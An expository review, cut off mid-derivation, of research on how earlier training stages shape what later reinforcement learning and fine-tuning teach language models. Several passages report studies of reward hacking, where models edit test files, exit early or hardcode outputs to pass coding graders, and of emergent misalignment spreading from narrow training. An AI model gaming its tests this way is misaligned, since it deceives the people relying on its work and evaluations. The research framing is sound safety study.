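The matrix P_B removes every component of the error that B's data constrain and leaves the other components unchanged. The difference between training on A then B and training on B alone is P_B times the change made by training on A. Training on B therefore completely erases the part of that change that B's data constrain, and the rest survives.

If each task constrains only one direction in weight space, the fraction of task A's weight change that survives later training equals the sine of the angle between the two tasks' directions. All of the change survives at 90 degrees, about 71% at 45 degrees, and none at 0 degrees.

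Evron and colleagues measured forgetting as the average squared error on the tasks seen so far, on a scale where total forgetting is 1. After one pass through two tasks, forgetting is at most ½ cos²θ sin²θ for an angle θ between the tasks. This bound is zero at 0 and 90 degrees and reaches its maximum of 0.125 at 45 degrees. Evron and colleagues prove that two tasks cause no forgetting, whatever the correct answers are, only if every angle between them is 0 or 90 degrees.

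At 0 degrees, A and B teach the same thing, so removing A has no effect, even though the model has not forgotten what A taught. An ablation that shows no effect can therefore mean either that the model lost what it learned from A or that B taught it too.

A model can forget much more over a long sequence of tasks than over a pair. Evron and colleagues constructed a chain in which each task closely resembles the one before it but most are nearly unrelated to the final one, and the model ends up forgetting almost everything. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that placing dissimilar tasks next to each other often lowered the average error faster than a random order, both on artificial data and in an image classification test. But it also gives sets of tasks for which a single pass in this order leaves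 a large error no matter how many tasks there are, while the error under a random order has a guaranteed bound that shrinks as the number of tasks grows. Similarity between tasks therefore doesn't provide an ordering rule that is safe in every case, even for a linear model.

None of these results covers environments that directly contradict each other, because no single setting of the weights can satisfy both. The example with targets of +1 and −1 is one such conflict. They also occur in practice, such as when one environment rewards long answers and another penalizes them.

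### Forgetting in reinforcement learning

NVIDIA's developers argue that reinforcement learning resists forgetting because the model learns from its own attempts, and a controlled comparison supports them. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or the reinforcement learning method GRPO. They trained dozens of models with different settings, then took those that performed similarly on the new task and tested their general skills, such as common-sense reasoning, factual knowledge and programming. The models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all of these skills, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning became substantially worse at them. The difference was largest in mathematics.

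The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had shifted from those of the starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues measured the shift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a prompt *x* and possible answers *y*, with π₀ for the starting model's probabilities and π for the trained model's, it is

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(*y*|*x*) log [π₀(*y*|*x*) / π(*y*|*x*)],

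summed over the answers and then averaged over prompts. If the starting model chooses each of two answers half the time, moving one of them to 40% gives a divergence of about 0.02, while moving it to 10% gives about 0.51.

The paper's most thorough test of the relationship between KL divergence and forgetting used a small image network, which had to label a digit with any digit of the same parity. For an image of a 4, the labels 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct, so many different models could solve the task perfectly. A curve based on the KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in this network, compared with 34% to 58% for three measures of how much the weights had changed. In the language models, the KL curve accounted for 71%.

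To find out why reinforcement learning shifts the model less, researchers compared four training methods on the science questions. Two trained on the model's own attempts and two on fixed answers from elsewhere, and one method in each pair also learned from wrong answers. The model forgot less with both methods that used its own attempts, and learning from wrong answers made little difference. In the digit task, the researchers could calculate which correct labels required the smallest shift. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that the size of the shift matters more than the training method.

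Shenfeld and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that reinforcement learning raises the probability of successful answers the model already gives, which leads to the nearest of the many possible solutions. The proof assumes rewards of 0 or 1 and a simplified class of models. It also concerns the reverse KL divergence, with π₀ and π swapped, which predicted forgetting slightly less well in the digit task. They acknowledge that they don't know how a larger shift damages older skills.

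This study measured the loss of skills that the model had before any of the new training, so it doesn't show whether a habit learned in an earlier reinforcement learning environment survives in the same way. If the relationship does carry over to such habits, developers could use saved checkpoints to measure how far each stage shifted the model from the checkpoint just before it. They could then see which stages most likely disturbed what the model had learned earlier, though one average figure per stage wouldn't show which learned behaviors were affected.

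Reinforcement learning can also make a model forget a good deal when rewards conflict, as when NVIDIA's human-preference stage damaged instruction following. A small change to the model is enough only if some nearby solution earns a high reward, and an environment that penalizes the earlier behavior may have none.

### Erased and masked behavior

So far, a single score has represented everything the model retains, but real models can retain things that a behavioral test doesn't detect. An earlier lesson is erased if later training leaves the model as it would have been without that lesson. It is masked if the behavior no longer appears in ordinary tests but the weights still contain something that could bring it back.

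Suppose that cheating on a coding task requires both the skill to find and edit the test file and a readiness to use that skill, and that the rate of cheating is the product of the two. Environment A raises both from 0 to 0.8, so the model cheats in 64% of attempts. Environment B then penalizes cheating, which lowers the readiness to 0 but leaves the skill at 0.8. An ablation of A at this point would show no effect on the cheating rate, because the model would never cheat with or without A. But if a third environment later raises the readiness to 0.8, the model trained on A cheats in 64% of attempts again, while a model trained without A still never cheats because it lacks the skill.

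Reinforcement learning may mask a habit without erasing it, because an update like GRPO's can only discourage what the model tries. If a habit appears in 1% of attempts, about 7.7% of groups of eight attempts contain it at least once. At 0.1%, the figure is 0.8%. The penalty applies less often as the habit becomes rare, so training may stop acting on it directly long before the weights have lost the underlying ability. A habit that B's tasks never bring out gets no direct penalty. Other updates might still erase it by accident, so this argument makes masking plausible but doesn't establish how common it is.

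Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) provide evidence in *Fresh in Memory* that traces of earlier training can persist after they stop being useful. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter language model in six stages on facts about famous people, whose names they had replaced with random aliases. Each stage covered different people but had the same form. They then examined the model's activations (the internal numbers it computes while processing text) as it answered questions about each alias. Using these activations, a linear classifier could tell first-stage aliases from last-stage ones with over 90% accuracy, even for aliases it hadn't been trained on.

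Next, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model for 30 more passes over all six datasets mixed together. This gave no advantage to treating early and late aliases differently, but the classifier could still tell them apart with about 63% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. In a second version with more natural wording, accuracy fell from about 80% to 60%. They suggest that training doesn't remove distinctions that don't interfere with its objective. Differences in the model's confidence or overall activation size didn't fully explain the result.

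The trace was also easy to miss. After four or more stages, activations for aliases from the first stage looked the same along one direction as those for aliases the model had never seen, but the two groups were clearly separate along another direction. A null result on a behavioral test may likewise reflect the choice of test. Tests without the Nerdy prompt, for example, would have made the goblin habit in OpenAI's model look far weaker.

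This experiment used supervised fine-tuning on facts, so it isn't direct evidence about habits learned from rewards. It also shows only that the activations carry information about training order. A model can retain a trace of an environment without any tendency to repeat what it learned there. Additional training taught the model to report which stage an alias came from, with about 80% accuracy on new aliases, so a model can learn to use this information.

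Relearning is a more direct test of masking. A developer would take the model trained on A then B and the one trained on B alone, train both on A, and compare how quickly each shows the behavior. In the example with two opposing environments, the models start at −0.64 and −0.80, and a phase of A brings them to 0.672 and 0.640. The visible difference at the start therefore accounts for a lead of only 0.032. A much larger lead would suggest that the model trained on A then B had retained something the score didn't show.

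Faster relearning could also come from the first model's extra training, since general practice with coding tasks might make it quicker to learn any new behavior. Training the comparison model on an equally long neutral substitute for the earlier environment before B, rather than on B alone, would control for this.

### Reading a near-zero ablation result

If a developer removes an early environment, repeats the rest of the run, and finds almost the same final behavior, at least four different histories could have produced that result.

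| What happened | Behavior right after the early environment | Final behavior in both models | Retraining on the early environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment never taught the behavior | Unchanged | Either high or low | No head start |
| Later training erased it | More common | Usually low | Little or no head start |
| Later training masked it | More common | Usually low | Clear head start |
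| Later training taught it as well | More common | High | Little left to learn |

Whichever history is true, the result shows that removing that environment from that place in the schedule, with the later training unchanged, wouldn't have fixed the final model. The result isn't evidence that the environment would be harmless at the end of the next run, where no later training would counteract it. The behavior could also return if the developers continue training the current model.

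A near-zero estimate may also come from a real effect that is too small for the experiment to detect. In the first example, the early effect is one-ninth the size of the late one. If the variation between runs is the same in both cases, detecting the smaller effect with equal confidence takes about 81 times as many runs. Because large training runs are expensive, developers will usually be least able to detect an environment's influence when the environment came early and later training worked against it.

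Measuring the behavior in the checkpoints saved just before and just after the early environment takes much less compute, because it requires no new training. If the behavior became much more common between those two checkpoints, the first history in the table is unlikely, and the developer can look for the later stage in which the behavior declined.

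## How does an earlier environment change what a later one teaches?

Even if later training erases what an environment taught, that environment may already have changed what the model learned next. This effect, called priming, can happen in at least two ways. Earlier training can lead the model to attempt something it would otherwise almost never try, which a later reward can then reinforce. It can also make the model's attempts more or less varied in general.

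### Behaviors the model rarely tries

In the negotiation study, for example, Hua and colleagues found that reinforcement learning alone couldn't improve the base model on Craigslist. A buyer in that environment earns more reward the closer the final price is to a private target, so it does better by opening below the target and raising its offer slowly. The base model opened below its target in only 3% of games. In one game with a $275 listing and a $209 target, it opened at $209 and paid the full $275, for a reward of 0.

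The researchers then fine-tuned the model on examples of bargaining before starting reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning increased the proportion of openings below the target to 71% and the average score from 0.318 to 0.397. Reinforcement learning now raised the score to 0.583. In the $275 negotiation, the trained model opened at $150, refused $250 and settled at $190, which earned full reward.

Hua and colleagues explain this by support, the range of behaviors a model produces often enough for training to reinforce. The base model did sometimes open low. But the reward depends on the whole negotiation, so a low first offer gains little if the model then gives in, which may be why 3% wasn't enough.

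A before-and-after comparison would attribute 0.079 of the improvement to fine-tuning and 0.186, or 70% of the total, to reinforcement learning. But if reinforcement learning adds nothing to the base model, removing the fine-tuning would eliminate the whole 0.265 improvement. The Shapley values are then 0.172 for fine-tuning and 0.093 for reinforcement learning, which reverses the ranking. Hua and colleagues give no score for the failed attempt, so these figures assume that its gain was zero.

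The fine-tuning also accounts for most of the 0.317 by which Craigslist training seemed to raise the Marketplace score in the transfer matrix. Fine-tuning on the bargaining examples had already raised the score from the base model's 0.174 to 0.444, a gain of about 0.270. Reinforcement learning on Craigslist added only 0.047.

### How a small head start grows

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) deliberately changed a behavior's starting probability. They fine-tuned one copy of each model to make a movie quote more likely and another to suppress it, then used reinforcement learning to reward both copies for producing the exact quote. The table shows how often each copy produced the quote before and after reinforcement learning.

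| Model | Quote made more likely | Unchanged model | Quote suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.75% → 99.6% | 3.52% → 99.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0% → 0% |

The largest unchanged model learned nothing because it never produced the quote. Qwen2-7B started at 3.52%, improved little for about 40 steps, and then learned the quote almost perfectly.

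A simple equation shows why small differences at the start can decide the outcome. Let *p* be the probability of a behavior that earns a reward of 1, while everything else earns 0. A basic policy-gradient update, the kind that GRPO refines, raises the log-odds of the behavior, log[*p*/(1 − *p*)], at a rate proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). The probability then changes as

d*p*/d*t* = *p*²(1 − *p*)²,

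where the unit of time absorbs the learning rate. When *p* is small, the wait before the behavior becomes common is roughly proportional to 1/*p*, so halving the starting probability doubles the wait.

This equation fits the three unchanged models that started above zero surprisingly well. If training lasts just long enough for a model starting at 0.48% to reach 10.0%, the equation predicts that a model starting at 0.31% will reach 0.8% and one starting at 3.52% will reach 99.4%. The measured values were 0.71% and 99.9%. The agreement is probably partly luck, because the models differ in size and may learn at different speeds. Still, it suggests that one process can produce both the apparent failures and the success. If so, the 1.5-billion-parameter model might have learned the quote with enough training.

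The reward also affects how much an environment depends on priming. Clay and colleagues ran a similar experiment on one competition mathematics problem, which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved in 3.9% of attempts. Rewarding only the correct final answer raised this to 10.2%, while giving partial credit for intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%. A copy fine-tuned on the answer beforehand started at 26.6% and reached 85.9% with the final-answer reward and 86.7% with partial credit.

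Removing the fine-tuning would therefore lower performance by about 76 points under one reward and raise it slightly under the other. With partial credit, the suppressed copy's average reward rose to about 0.6, but it still never solved the problem in 128 attempts. These results come from a single problem with carefully designed partial credit, and few real environments offer such detailed feedback.

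### Skills that work only in combination

A rewarded behavior may require several skills, and earlier training can teach each skill without teaching the model to combine them. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, starting again from 0 after 9. The rewarded problems required a sequence of two to four operations, including both F and G.

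Qu gave small models different supervised training, then the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only fully correct solutions. The table shows success rates on new problems before and after reinforcement learning.

| Earlier training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
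| F, then 100 combined examples | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

For both Qwen models, neither separate practice with G nor the 100 combined examples helped alone, but together they made reinforcement learning effective. Removing either one would eliminate the final skill, so an investigator who removed only one could easily attribute the skill entirely to it.

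Gemma learned the combination even though, before reinforcement learning, it had solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each. Qu later checked the training problems and found that the original model could solve six of the 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts. So 9,600 failures on test problems didn't establish that the model had no chance of solving problems of this kind. A developer who sees no sign of a habit just before a training stage should be similarly careful about assuming that the stage introduced it.

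Testing each skill separately can also give misleading results. The models whose training included G only within 300 combined examples almost never performed G correctly when tested on it alone, but they used it successfully in some complete solutions.

Qu's tasks are artificial, but general reasoning habits may prime a model in a similar way. According to Qu, *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi et al., 2025) identified four useful habits: checking work, abandoning a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backward from a goal. Models that started without these habits improved less from the same reinforcement learning. Continued pretraining on text rich in such reasoning could let a model that had stopped improving keep improving.

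The variety of methods a model learns before reinforcement learning can matter more than its initial accuracy. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) fine-tuned copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles. One copy learned to work forward from the start, another to work backward from the result, and a third to choose between the two methods at random. All three solved about 80% of the puzzles. After the same reinforcement learning on harder puzzles, the forward copy leveled off at about 60% and the backward copy at about 50%, while the mixed copy reached at least 95%.

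The mixed copy improved mainly because it learned which method suited which puzzle. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new methods emerge during reinforcement learning. Before that stage, the examples of the less suitable method for each puzzle seemed useless because they made the model's choice of method unreliable, but they gave reinforcement learning alternatives to select from.

### Math before chat, and chat before math

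Earlier training can also change the variety of a model's attempts without targeting any particular behavior. Researchers often measure this variety with entropy. For the next token (a word or part of a word), it is

*H* = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*),

summed over every possible token *v*. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is about 1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is about 0.17.

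Low entropy makes it more likely that all the attempts at a prompt earn the same reward, and GRPO learns nothing from a prompt when that happens. If the reward depends only on that one token, eight attempts in the low-entropy case will all use the most likely token about 78% of the time. With four equally likely tokens, eight attempts will almost never all use the same one.

*Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* uses entropy to explain an order effect. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B on math and chat in both orders, making two passes over each domain's data. The math score is an average over three problem sets, and the chat score is an average over three tests of conversation and writing.

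| Training | Math score | Chat score |
|---|---|---|
| Math only | 61.3 | 3.3 |
| Chat only | 54.8 | 47.9 |
| Math, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 |
| Chat, then math | 60.4 | 41.0 |

The model learned less from chat training when it had trained on math first, ending 9.6 points below the chat-only model. Training on chat first reduced what it learned from math by much less. The paper's text gives this reduction as 1.3 points, but the scores in its tables give 0.9.

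Entropy usually fell during math training and rose during chat training. When math came first, the model had lower entropy on chat prompts than a model trained only on chat, so it presumably explored fewer kinds of answer. When chat came first, the model began math training with higher entropy and could explore more. The researchers recommend training early on domains that keep entropy high.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because the researchers didn't vary entropy independently. Some of their results also fit it poorly. Doubling the initial math training slightly raised the later chat score, to 39.3, although entropy may have stopped falling by then. Most of the chat deficit came from one test, AlpacaEval, where the math-first model scored 35.4 and the chat-only model 57.2. On creative writing, where less variety might be expected to hurt, the math-first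 model scored 43.9 and the chat-only model 41.7. Training another model, Llama-3.1-8B, on math first caused no deficit, with a chat score of 31.0 compared with 29.2 for chat training alone.

Forgetting in the Qwen runs was also uneven. Math training after chat left the chat score 6.9 points below the chat-only result, while chat training after math left the math score only 1.3 points below the math-only result. In Llama, math training after chat reduced the chat score to −0.1, which is possible because one of the chat tests allows negative scores.

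Comparing raw points exaggerates the difference between the domains, because the chat scores had much more room to vary. The chat-only model beat the math-only model by 44.6 points on chat, while the math-only model led by 6.5 points on math. As a share of those leads, the domain trained second lost about 22% if it was chat and 14% if it was math, and the domain trained first lost about 15% if it was chat and 20% if it was math. On this scale the domains look much more alike, and math was forgotten slightly more than chat.

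The effect was larger with instruction following as a third stage. The two Qwen models began that stage with nearly equal instruction-following scores, 24.8 after math then chat and 24.4 after chat then math. Training raised the score to only 26.2 in the math-first model, but to 39.2 in the chat-first model. After the same stage, the math score was 0.9 in the math-first model and 59.9 in the chat-first model.

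The model's math score may have fallen to 0.9 because of how it presented its answers rather than because it lost mathematical ability. The model still had the better score on general knowledge and logic, and in preliminary runs math scores had dropped sharply after chat training when the math reward didn't enforce an answer format. The paper doesn't explain the collapse and reports only one result for each order. Even so, a developer who saw only the run that started with math might conclude that the instruction-following environment teaches little and destroys mathematical skill, while one who saw only the other run might conclude nearly the opposite.

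### Priming an unwanted habit

The same process can encourage reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the grader instead of doing the task. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes an environment where the model can edit both its solution and the file that tests it. Some models learned to hack there without first being fine-tuned on hacking examples. Others hacked only if their earlier fine-tuning had included a small amount of hacking, and reinforcement learning then made the behavior more common.

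The order of tasks within an environment can affect when hacking becomes detectable. *SimHack* (2026) presents a tool for predicting this onset in a reinforcement learning run. In tests that varied the prompt order, model size, learning rate and number of attempts, the tool captured the resulting shifts in onset. If an investigator dates a habit by when it first becomes detectable, the date may therefore reflect prompt order as well as the flaw that the model exploited.

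The starting model can also affect how widely bad behavior spreads. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that rewarding models for wrong answers in narrow areas such as health advice caused emergent misalignment, meaning harmful behavior well outside those areas. The effect was stronger in models trained only to be helpful than in models that had also received safety training. The paper suggests that the starting model may matter more in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning because the model generates the attempts it learns from.

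Earlier training isn't always enough to change the outcome. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers gave gpt-oss-20b several stages of character training, meant to instill particular rules or values, and then trained it in coding environments that it could hack. They tested it on new coding tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so the model could pass only by cheating. Character training did not prevent the hacking. This may be because it left some chance of cheating, and the movie-quote experiment shows that reinforcement learning can build on a chance of only a few percent.

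*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether earlier training could stop reward hacking from leading to broader misconduct. The researchers first trained a 70-billion-parameter model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. They then used reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which the model could pass by exiting early or hardcoding the expected outputs. The documents did not prevent emergent misalignment.

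This experiment also included a version of the environment with the flaws patched. This version kept the coding tasks but removed the opportunity to hack, so comparing the two versions separates the effect of rewarding hacks from the effect of training on more code. The researchers trained four models in each condition that used the documents.

### Dividing the blame

Suppose an early environment raises the rate at which a model edits test files from 1% to 5%, perhaps because its tasks legitimately require writing tests. A later coding environment then rewards those edits by mistake. The equation for a rewarded behavior gives these final rates for later stages of different lengths.

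| Length of later stage | With early environment | Without early environment | Removal effect of early environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% | 4 points |
| 40 | 91% | 1.6% | 90 points |
| 130 | 99% | 94% | 5 points |

The early environment is the same in every row. In the middle row, it gives the habit enough of a head start to grow rapidly before training ends. In the last row, the later stage is long enough for the habit to grow rapidly even without the early environment, so removing it has little effect. The result of an ablation can therefore depend heavily on the length of a stage that the investigator didn't change.

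In the middle row, removing the early environment lowers the final rate by 90 points, and removing the later one lowers it by 86. These effects can't be shares of the increase, because they add up to 176 points and the habit rose by only 90. The Shapley value assigns about 47 points to the early environment and 43 to the later one. With the longer stage in the last row, it assigns about 4 and 94. But these shares can't be used to tell which environment primed the model and which amplified the habit.

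Neither ablation alone reveals this. If removing the early environment cuts the rate from 91% to 1.6%, that environment might have taught the whole habit while the later one merely left it in place. If removing the later environment cuts the rate to 5%, the later one might have taught nearly all of it without any help. To rule out both explanations, the investigator needs the rates with neither environment, with each one alone, and with both. Here they are 1%, 5%, 1.6% and 91%. About 86 points appear only when the environments are combined:

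91 − 5 − 1.6 + 1 ≈ 86.

In a run with only these two stages, the checkpoint saved before training gives the 1%, the one saved between the stages gives the 5%, and the final model gives the 91%. The developer needs only one more run, with the later environment alone, to get the 1.6%. If other environments came before, between or after these two, the checkpoints would include their effects too, and the developer would need more runs to separate them.

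A developer can often choose a fix without determining how much each environment contributed to the model's habit of editing tests. Correcting the later reward stops that environment from amplifying the habit, whatever the model learned before. Removing the early environment could also remove a legitimate skill and, if the later stage is long enough, only delay the habit. But if the developer corrects only the later reward, the model will still edit test files 5% of the time when it enters the next environment, where a similar flaw could amplify the habit again.

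## Why can the same training act differently on two checkpoints that behave alike?

In the priming experiments, earlier training changed something a developer could have measured before the next stage began, such as how often the model opened a negotiation below its target. But two checkpoints can score the same on the relevant tests and still respond differently to identical training.

Let *B*(θ) be the rate of a behavior in a model with weights θ, and let *g*(θ) be the gradient of the loss in the next stage. One small step of size η changes the behavior by about

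Δ*B* ≈ −η ∇*B*(θ) · *g*(θ),

where ∇*B*(θ) is the slope of the behavior as the weights change. Testing two checkpoints compares their values of *B*, but their response to training depends on the two slopes. Models can agree on the first without agreeing on either of the others.

### Six models that differ in their last pretraining text

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, looked for such differences in OLMo-2-1B, an open language model with 1 billion parameters. They made six copies of a checkpoint that had trained on about 49 billion tokens, then trained each copy on 500 million more, about 1% of the earlier total, from a different source. The sources were general web text, web text chosen with another filter, mathematical web pages, artificial educational text, writing about values and how AI should behave, and safety text. The safety text contained harmful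 scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those drafts.

All six copies then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. They next went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The pairs rewarded helpful answers and weren't aimed at safety, but this stage made every model refuse fewer harmful requests. The table shows average refusal rates on three sets of harmful requests for the six copies and a seventh model that skipped the extra 500 million tokens.

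| Last pretraining text | Refusal before DPO | Refusal after DPO | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety text | 88.2% | 64.2% | 24.0 |
| General web text | 89.5% | 57.3% | 32.2 |
| No extra text | 87.6% | 49.8% | 37.8 |

The safety-text model started slightly lower and ended higher, so a stronger initial tendency to refuse can't explain the result.

Lu and colleagues then replaced DPO with reinforcement learning, using GRPO to train the models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The web-text and safety-text models learned the task about equally well, reaching 59.4% and 58.7% accuracy. During training, refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web-text model but only 6.1 in the safety-text model. On a second arithmetic task, it fell by 18.2 and 10.5 points, again with nearly equal accuracy. Because neither reward involved refusal, these are the closest of their experiments to the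 problem of an unexpected behavior after reinforcement learning.

In a check with one random seed, DPO moved the weights of both models by almost exactly the same relative amount, so the safety-text model wasn't simply harder to change. The researchers also compared the models along an internal direction associated with refusal, but this didn't cleanly separate them, so the mechanism is still unknown.

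"Behave alike" means that the models scored similarly on the tests the researchers ran, and some of those tests weren't very informative. After DPO, both models scored between 25% and 26% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing earns 25%. The safety-text model was also slightly weaker in general ability, by about 0.9 points, and this gap was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Pairwise tests found no significant difference in refusal between the safety-text model and any other at that point, but a joint test of all six models gives an *F* statistic of 3.3 (*p* ≈ 0.04, with three seeds per model). The six models were close but not identical, and a more sensitive test might have revealed the relevant difference before the next stage did.

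The kind of text mattered, but the pattern was less clear than the comparison between safety and web text suggests. Mathematical text and the second kind of web text gave no protection. The writing about AI behavior had little overall effect even though it contained more explicit refusal phrases than the safety text, which is evidence that the model didn't merely memorize how refusals sound. Artificial educational text is harder to explain because it strongly protected refusal on one of the three tests, and after DPO the model trained on it had an overall refusal rate that wasn't significantly different from the safety-text model's (*p* = 0.59).

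### Putting the safety text first or last

To test whether the position of the safety text mattered, Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on safety text and the second kind of web text, in opposite orders. Both copies therefore trained on the same billion tokens before identical fine-tuning and DPO. The table shows the points of refusal lost during DPO.

| Test | Safety text last | Safety text first |
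|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2.6 | 12.7 |
| BeaverTails | 25.2 | 44.2 |
| XSTest-unsafe | 34.8 | 50.7 |
| Average | 20.9 | 35.9 |

The order effect is 15 points, and when the safety text came first, the model lost about as much refusal as models that had never trained on that text. The intervening web text seems to have removed the protection. A developer running ordinary refusal tests wouldn't have noticed the loss, because the protection doesn't show up as a higher refusal rate.

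The protection also faded when the safety text was a smaller part of the model's history. On unfiltered test prompts, it was 9.1 points from the 49-billion-token checkpoint, 3.0 points from the 504-billion-token checkpoint, and about 0.5 points from the 4-trillion-token checkpoint. The 3.0-point figure has a standard deviation of 4.5 points across seeds, so the true effect there could easily be zero.

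Part of this decline may have another cause. The web-text model from the 4-trillion-token checkpoint still refused about 85% of harmful requests after DPO, so it can have lost at most 15 points, which left less loss for the safety text to prevent. A second comparison avoids this problem by keeping the 49-billion-token starting point and shortening the safety text. The effect was still clear with 50 million tokens of safety text but almost absent with 5 million. It isn't obvious how these percentages apply to reinforcement learning, which uses relatively few tokens but acts directly on the model's behavior.

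The safety text preserved a general readiness to refuse. The safety-text model kept 13.5 more points of refusal than the web-text model on a set of safe or borderline requests that models often refuse by mistake, and 11.3 more on a matching set of toxic requests. A separate classifier showed at most a weak difference in how harmful the two models' answers were, so the result does not show that safety text made the model safer.

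The main results each use three seeds, which cover only fine-tuning, the later training, and evaluation. Lu and colleagues don't report repeating the 500-million-token stage with new seeds, so the spread between seeds leaves out any variation from that stage. Other experiments partly make up for this. A new model trained on the safety text once, instead of 2.3 times, kept most of the protection. The researchers also repeated the comparison on Pythia-1B, from a different model family, where DPO removed 25.3 points of refusal after web text and 10.5 after safety text. Those two models were less well matched, with starting refusal rates of 84.3% and 79.6%. The step-by-step curves comparing all six original models used only one seed.

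### Two ways to hold the same skill

Two models can perform a task equally well while storing the skill in different places, which may be why the same training affects them differently. Suppose a skill needs a total strength of 1. One model has all of it in a feature that other tasks also use, while another has 0.3 in that shared feature and 0.7 in a separate one that only this skill uses. If the next stage of training resets the shared feature to 0 and never activates the separate one, the first model loses the skill completely and the second keeps 70% of it.

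Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) propose a similar explanation for their results in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*. They pretrained models with 135 million parameters on web text mixed with anywhere from none to all of a music dataset. They then trained each model on the music data until the model stopped improving, and finally on chemistry. The models had nearly the same loss on music just before the chemistry training, but those that had seen more music during pretraining had forgotten less of it afterward.

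The models with more music in pretraining had also seen more music in total, so a second experiment kept the total fixed. Every model saw the music data once, with some of it in pretraining and the rest in the later music stage. Moving music into pretraining raised the loss on music before the chemistry stage but lowered it afterward. A developer choosing by music loss before the chemistry stage would therefore have picked the models that did worst on music after it.

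The theoretical explanation uses a linear network with two layers, in which the strength σ of each feature is the product of a weight in the first layer and a weight in the second. If the two weights start out equal, training changes the strength at the rate

dσ/d*t* = 2σ(*s* − σ),

where *s* is the strength that the data call for and the unit of time absorbs the learning rate. A feature that starts at 0 never grows. Pretraining without music leaves the music-only features at 0, so later music training can improve only by altering features that other tasks share, and chemistry training then overwrites them. A little music in pretraining is enough to get the separate features started.

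Real networks don't have features at exactly zero, and the benefit wasn't universal. In 1-billion-parameter models, mixing instruction data into pretraining improved the trade-off between keeping the old skill and learning the new one with one dataset, but not noticeably with another. Feng and colleagues also examined a public 7-billion-parameter model, whose pretraining they couldn't change. The model forgot about a quarter as much on examples that were familiar before fine-tuning as on unfamiliar examples that it handled equally well after fine-tuning. This fits the theory but is only a correlation. They didn't test preference training or reinforcement learning as the final stage.

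Early exposure helped in this study, while safety text helped only when it came last in the other. These results don't directly conflict, because the designs differed. The music was mixed into the web text, whereas the safety text came in one block, and the model trained on that block first then trained on 500 million tokens of other data. The music models also trained further on music before the chemistry stage.

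An incomplete test can easily make models look more alike than they are. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026) pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens, with or without a small share of specialized text on music, chemistry or mathematical proofs. The models had similar losses on general text, but those that had already seen the specialized text forgot less general knowledge when fine-tuned on it. They also had lower loss on that text before fine-tuning and so needed less adjustment. Testing the models on the specialized text would have revealed this difference.

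The best time to introduce the specialized text also depended on how much of it there was. With 300 million tokens of music, mixing it in from the start worked well. With 30 million, the model did better when the music appeared only in the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining, because starting earlier meant repeating it too often. Baek and colleagues found that 3 million tokens were too few even with the later start.

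### When the same sample helps and then harms

The models compared so far had trained on different data, or on the same data in different orders. A model's response to a given sample can also change during a single run on unchanging data.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, define the influence of sample *i* on sample *j* as the change in *j*'s loss when training gives slightly more weight to *i*. To estimate it, they generate many slightly altered versions of a checkpoint and calculate

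influence of *i* on *j* = −Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ),

where ℓᵢ and ℓⱼ are the losses on the two samples. If versions that do better on *i* also tend to do better on *j*, the covariance is positive and the influence is negative, meaning that more weight on *i* lowers *j*'s loss.

Their theory treats a transition in learning as a shift of probability from one kind of solution to another. Let π be the probability of the new kind, and let Δᵢ and Δⱼ be the changes in average loss on the two samples between the old kind and the new. The covariance is then

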